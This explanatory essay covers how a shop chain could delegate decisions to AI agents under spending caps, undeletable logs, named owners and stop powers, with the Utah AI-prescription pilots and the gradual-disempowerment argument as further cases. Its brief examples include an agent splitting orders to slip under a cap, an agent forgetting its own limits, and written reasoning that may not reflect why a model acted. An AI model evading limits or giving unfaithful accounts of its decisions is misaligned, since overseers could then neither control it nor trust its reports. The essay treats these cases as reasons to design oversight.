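| Moving money between budgets | Move up to £1,000 a month within one shop's budget, but never out of safety | A larger sum; a move between shops; any cut to safety | Finance director | Balances before and after, the reason, any objection | Move the money back while it is unspent |
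| Price change | Change a price by up to 10% a week without going below cost | A larger change; any change to baby formula or other essentials | Operations director | Old price, new price, cost, reason | Restore the price; refund customers who overpaid |
| Dismissal | Gather the attendance record and the relevant rules | Every case | Area manager | Evidence, the employee's reply, the area manager's reasons | Appeal to the operations director; reinstate with back pay |

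Several triggers have nothing to do with money. A safety notice about baby formula, for example, has to stop an order whatever its size. Head office can enforce this by locking the product's code in the ordering system, which works even if the agent ignores the supplier's email.

The agent makes no recommendation about dismissals, because managers tend to accept software's suggestions and, in Andon Labs' replays, different models disagreed about the same employee. The area manager has to write down her own reasons, a requirement the framework suggests for high-risk approvals.

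Each person named in the table needs the time and power to do the job. The store manager can fairly answer for a rota that she had time to read and could change. The operations director should answer for the limits and for how many decisions each owner has to handle. Gartner's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight* recommends that firms consider the number of people and agents in each team, and how freely the agents act, before they give a manager a larger team.

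The framework adds the useful rule that nobody should give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A store manager who may spend £1,000 can't authorise her agent to spend £5,000.

It also suggests measuring how often people override the agent and how quickly they approve its requests. A low override rate can mean that the agent is good or that managers approve everything. The chain could find out which by adding a rota that breaks the rest rules to the queue each month, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, and blocking it from publication whether or not the manager notices.

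### Caps, logs and the power to stop an agent

Each shop needs the weekly cap of £30,000 as well as the limit on each order, because an agent could otherwise place ten orders of £4,900 and spend £49,000. The payment system should enforce both limits, because an agent may lose track of a limit that appears only in its instructions, as Luna did with its own handbook.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, does this for its payroll, according to another case study in the framework. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources sets a ceiling equal to basic salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the limits and blocks anything outside them. It also keeps bank details and salaries away from the agent, so nobody can trick the agent into revealing them.

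A cap limits the size of an error but does not catch errors that keep the total below it. If the chain's 600 shop staff earn £900,000 a month and the margin is 3%, the cap is £927,000. That would stop an agent from paying everyone twice, but not from overpaying by £20,000.

Finding smaller errors depends on the records. The framework recommends logs that nobody can delete, and an outside auditor should be able to follow them without help from the agent or its supplier. For each decision, the auditor needs to see what information the agent had, which version of the rules applied, what the agent did and who approved it. The agent's own explanation can't replace these records because, the framework warns, a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect why it acted.

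A store manager should be able to stop the agent in her shop without asking permission. She also needs a fallback, such as last week's rota, the reorder formula and a payment card with a modest limit. Andon Market had no such fallback when Luna went offline. The framework recommends that systems refuse an action by default when the person supervising it can't be reached. This is sensible for a payment to a new supplier, but it could leave a broken freezer unrepaired while the area manager is on holiday. Every owner in the table therefore needs a deputy.

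Incident reports let the board see problems that the agent's summaries leave out. A person should write each report and record what happened, who lost out and how long it took anyone to notice. Reports should also cover near misses, since a minor mistake such as Mona's egg order can reveal what information an agent lacks. Owners will hide these problems if the chain treats every report as an admission of guilt.

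Insurance can give the chain a financial reason to take the other precautions. If the chain has a 2% chance each year of a £500,000 claim over an agent's decision, the expected cost is £10,000 a year, and an insurer would charge somewhat more. If caps and logs cut the chance to 1%, the expected cost falls to £5,000, and an insurer who can verify the precautions has reason to lower the premium. The chain would need to check that its policy covers decisions made by software. Insurance also pays only for harm the chain is liable for, and a chain with full cover has less to lose from carelessness.

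### Loosening supervision in stages

A chain can revise these limits over time. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Supervision of the AI loosens as evidence accumulates, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | What doctors do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
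| Up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes; a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None stated |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the AI may prescribe only treatments for the skin's surface and that human clinicians handle anything else. The company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand and sends the state monthly reports. To reach the next stage, the AI must agree with the doctors 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing.

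The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system. The company's terms of service may not exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Outside auditors vetted by the state can obtain data that does not identify patients.

A small trial can rule out only common problems. If the AI seriously harmed 3% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance that the first 100 came through safely. With 500 patients, the chance would be the same if the AI harmed 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne cream, which rarely does serious harm, but not for a more dangerous drug.

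Automation bias may raise the agreement rate if the doctors see the AI's prescription before they form their own opinion. The rate would be more informative if they wrote their own prescription first.

An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. After five months, the pilot was still in its first stage. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. The sample was small and the figures came from the company's own doctors, but 91% would not meet the standard set for Nolla, which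 suggests that the doctors' review can be more than a formality.

According to Drug Topics (2026), a doctor's name will appear on the prescription even when Doctronic's AI decides alone, and the company has acknowledged that it and its doctors are liable for problems. A patient therefore knows whom to hold responsible. But a doctor who never saw the prescription could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors she had no control over, unless she can inspect the system and stop it.

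The chain could introduce its scheduling agent in the same way. At 40 rotas a week, the agent would complete its first 100 in two and a half weeks and 500 in twelve and a half. A trial that began in September could end before the Christmas rush, when rotas are hardest, so the chain should also require the agent to work through a busy season. It should return the agent to the first stage when the supplier replaces the underlying model. Under the framework, a new model is a material change that may need a full review.

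### What product managers delegate

Workers already decide for themselves what to delegate to AI. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, studied product managers at Microsoft, who connect a software product's business goals with its users' needs and the engineers' work. Between April and June 2025, they invited 5,111 product managers in one division to take a survey, and 885 did. They also checked the usage records of the 731 who agreed, and interviewed 15.

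Among participants who did not manage other people, 73% used AI to draft or improve documents, 52% to summarise them and 33% to write emails. Fewer used it for user research or data analysis (22%) or for prototypes and code (12%). Participants were more reluctant to delegate work they felt personally responsible for, such as product specifications, or work central to their professional identity. A former journalist, for example, preferred to write without AI.

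One participant who had handed a newsletter to AI said the software was responsible for it, "but I am still accountable", because it went out under the participant's name. Another wrote that "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors". Ulloa and colleagues grouped these individual comments into themes but didn't report what share of product managers agreed. Only 17% of those invited took part, and all worked at a company that sells AI and encourages staff to use it.

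People may also be less strict in practice than in principle. Most managers in the survey said they used AI to support performance reviews in some way, for instance to summarise colleagues' feedback about an employee. A manager who reads only the summary still signs the review, but she sees only the criticisms the AI included. One product manager described colleagues who passed on AI-written work without revising it and left others to fix it. About one manager in four reported pressure from senior leaders to use more AI, which makes such habits harder to resist.

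### The case for removing people

Some writers want firms to drop many of these approvals. Paul Cheek, a lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management, argues in a book published in 2026 that firms will fall behind if they insist on human approval for decisions "that a machine could have made yesterday". His examples in *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks* are pricing, supply routes and customer queries, where he says the time people spend on meetings and consensus is a bottleneck rather than a safety feature. He compares letting machines decide with automatic emergency braking, which acts before a driver has seen the danger.

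Cheek accepts that a new agent slows a firm down at first, because people spend longer checking its work than they would have spent doing it themselves. He calls this a "reliability tax" and thinks the firms that persist until they can trust the agent will win. He would still keep people for decisions where a machine's mistake could do serious damage.

The braking comparison supports less than Cheek suggests. A car has a fraction of a second to avoid a crash, and the result is soon clear. A shop can usually wait an hour to change a price, and may not learn for months whether switching to a cheaper supplier was a mistake. He is right about routine price changes and stock orders, where the agent can act alone under the delegation table. His argument is weaker for moving money between budgets, because the area manager who would lose the money may have no chance to object except in a meeting.

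Andon Labs made a stronger prediction when it opened its San Francisco shop. It warned that eventually "humans will not be able to stay in the loop" and that it would be unable to keep its guarantees to staff, blooloop's *Andon Market* reports. The company believes this future is coming regardless and wants to study it first. It also sells an agent for running companies, so it stands to gain if others believe the prediction.

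Competition could make it come true, because a rival that doesn't pay for checks can charge less. How much less depends on which decisions the chain checks. On the earlier illustrative figures, reviewing all 2,400 decisions a day would cost the chain £1,440 a day, or about £13,100 a year per shop. For a shop with £2 million in annual sales and a 2.5% profit margin, that would take more than a quarter of its £50,000 profit. Reviewing only the 180 riskiest decisions each day, which pays for itself on the same figures, would cost less than £1,000 a year per shop.

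Competition is therefore likely to stop firms from having people approve every decision, but it gives firms little reason to abandon well-chosen checks. The risk that they will is greater where customers, staff or suppliers bear most of the harm.

### The case for keeping them

Liability shifts some of the cost of that harm back to the firm, so a chain that must compensate customers, and may face a fine like Uber's, has a financial reason to keep a person involved. Liability works best when someone can trace the harm to a decision. An employee knows that she has lost her job, but a customer who paid 4% too much for nappies will probably never find out.

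Trust is another reason for firms to keep someone answerable, particularly for decisions that judge people. In experiments, workers accepted schedules made by software more readily than its evaluations of their performance. A chain that lets an AI agent fire people may find it harder to hire. Customers may care less about who sets a price than about whether someone can correct a mistake, so the chain could lose their trust if it removes the staff who handle complaints.

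Firms that ignore both may change course after costly mistakes. Gartner warns that companies that give managers larger teams without accounting for the extra work of supervising AI agents will probably have to rehire middle managers. It reports that 75% of heads of human resources say managers are more overwhelmed than ever. Gartner sells advice to these executives, and their impressions don't prove that AI is the cause. However, Meta's renewed search for team leaders is consistent with the warning.

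The evidence suggests that firms will keep people involved in decisions where the law requires it or mistakes are visible and expensive. They will probably keep spending caps everywhere, because caps cost almost nothing. Human approval of frequent, small decisions is much more likely to disappear, often without anyone formally abolishing it. For example, an operations director who sees a good record may double an AI agent's £5,000 order limit each year. Each increase would look reasonable, but after five years the agent could place a £160,000 order without approval.

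### Can many sensible handovers add up to a loss of control?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of drift could happen to a whole society. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need their labour, spending and taxes. As AI takes over more of the work, they need people less, and people lose some of their influence. Changes in one area reinforce those in others. For example, firms that depend on AI grow richer and use their money to seek laws that favour AI. None of this requires a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual result could be an existential catastrophe, with humanity permanently losing influence over its future.

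This could happen on a small scale between a chain of shops, its suppliers and its bank. The chain lets an agent order stock, the suppliers let agents negotiate sales, and the bank lets an agent set the chain's credit limit. Each firm has a named owner for its agent and a way to stop it. But if no one at the chain still knows how to order stock by hand, and the suppliers' systems respond only to other agents, the operations director can't stop the chain's agent without emptying the shelves. A delegation table that tests one decision at a time would miss this, because each order was reversible even though the arrangement as a whole no longer is.

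*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption that AI would progress without interruption while people gradually lost power. The objection has some force, because people who lose their jobs and influence may strike, stop buying or vote for restrictions, any of which could slow the investment AI depends on. However, a disruption big enough to halt this loss of power might do great harm, and small handovers of authority may provoke no resistance.

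Another objection is that people will still own the firms. If agents do what their owners want, workers and managers will probably lose power to shareholders, which is a serious but different problem. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that owners who don't understand what their agents are doing have only formal authority. How much real authority owners have depends on how well they can check their agents, which varies between firms.

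The argument also lacks direct evidence and is a theory about where incentives lead. Managers' share of the American workforce grew through four decades of office automation, and firms that hand over too much can hire people back. But hiring people back works only while some people still know how to do the job, which is the strongest reason to take the argument seriously.

The chain could test this by having each shop run without the agent for one ordinary week a year. If that takes each store manager ten extra hours at £18 an hour, the exercise costs £7,200 across the 40 shops. If a shop can't get through the week, stopping the agent isn't a practical option there.
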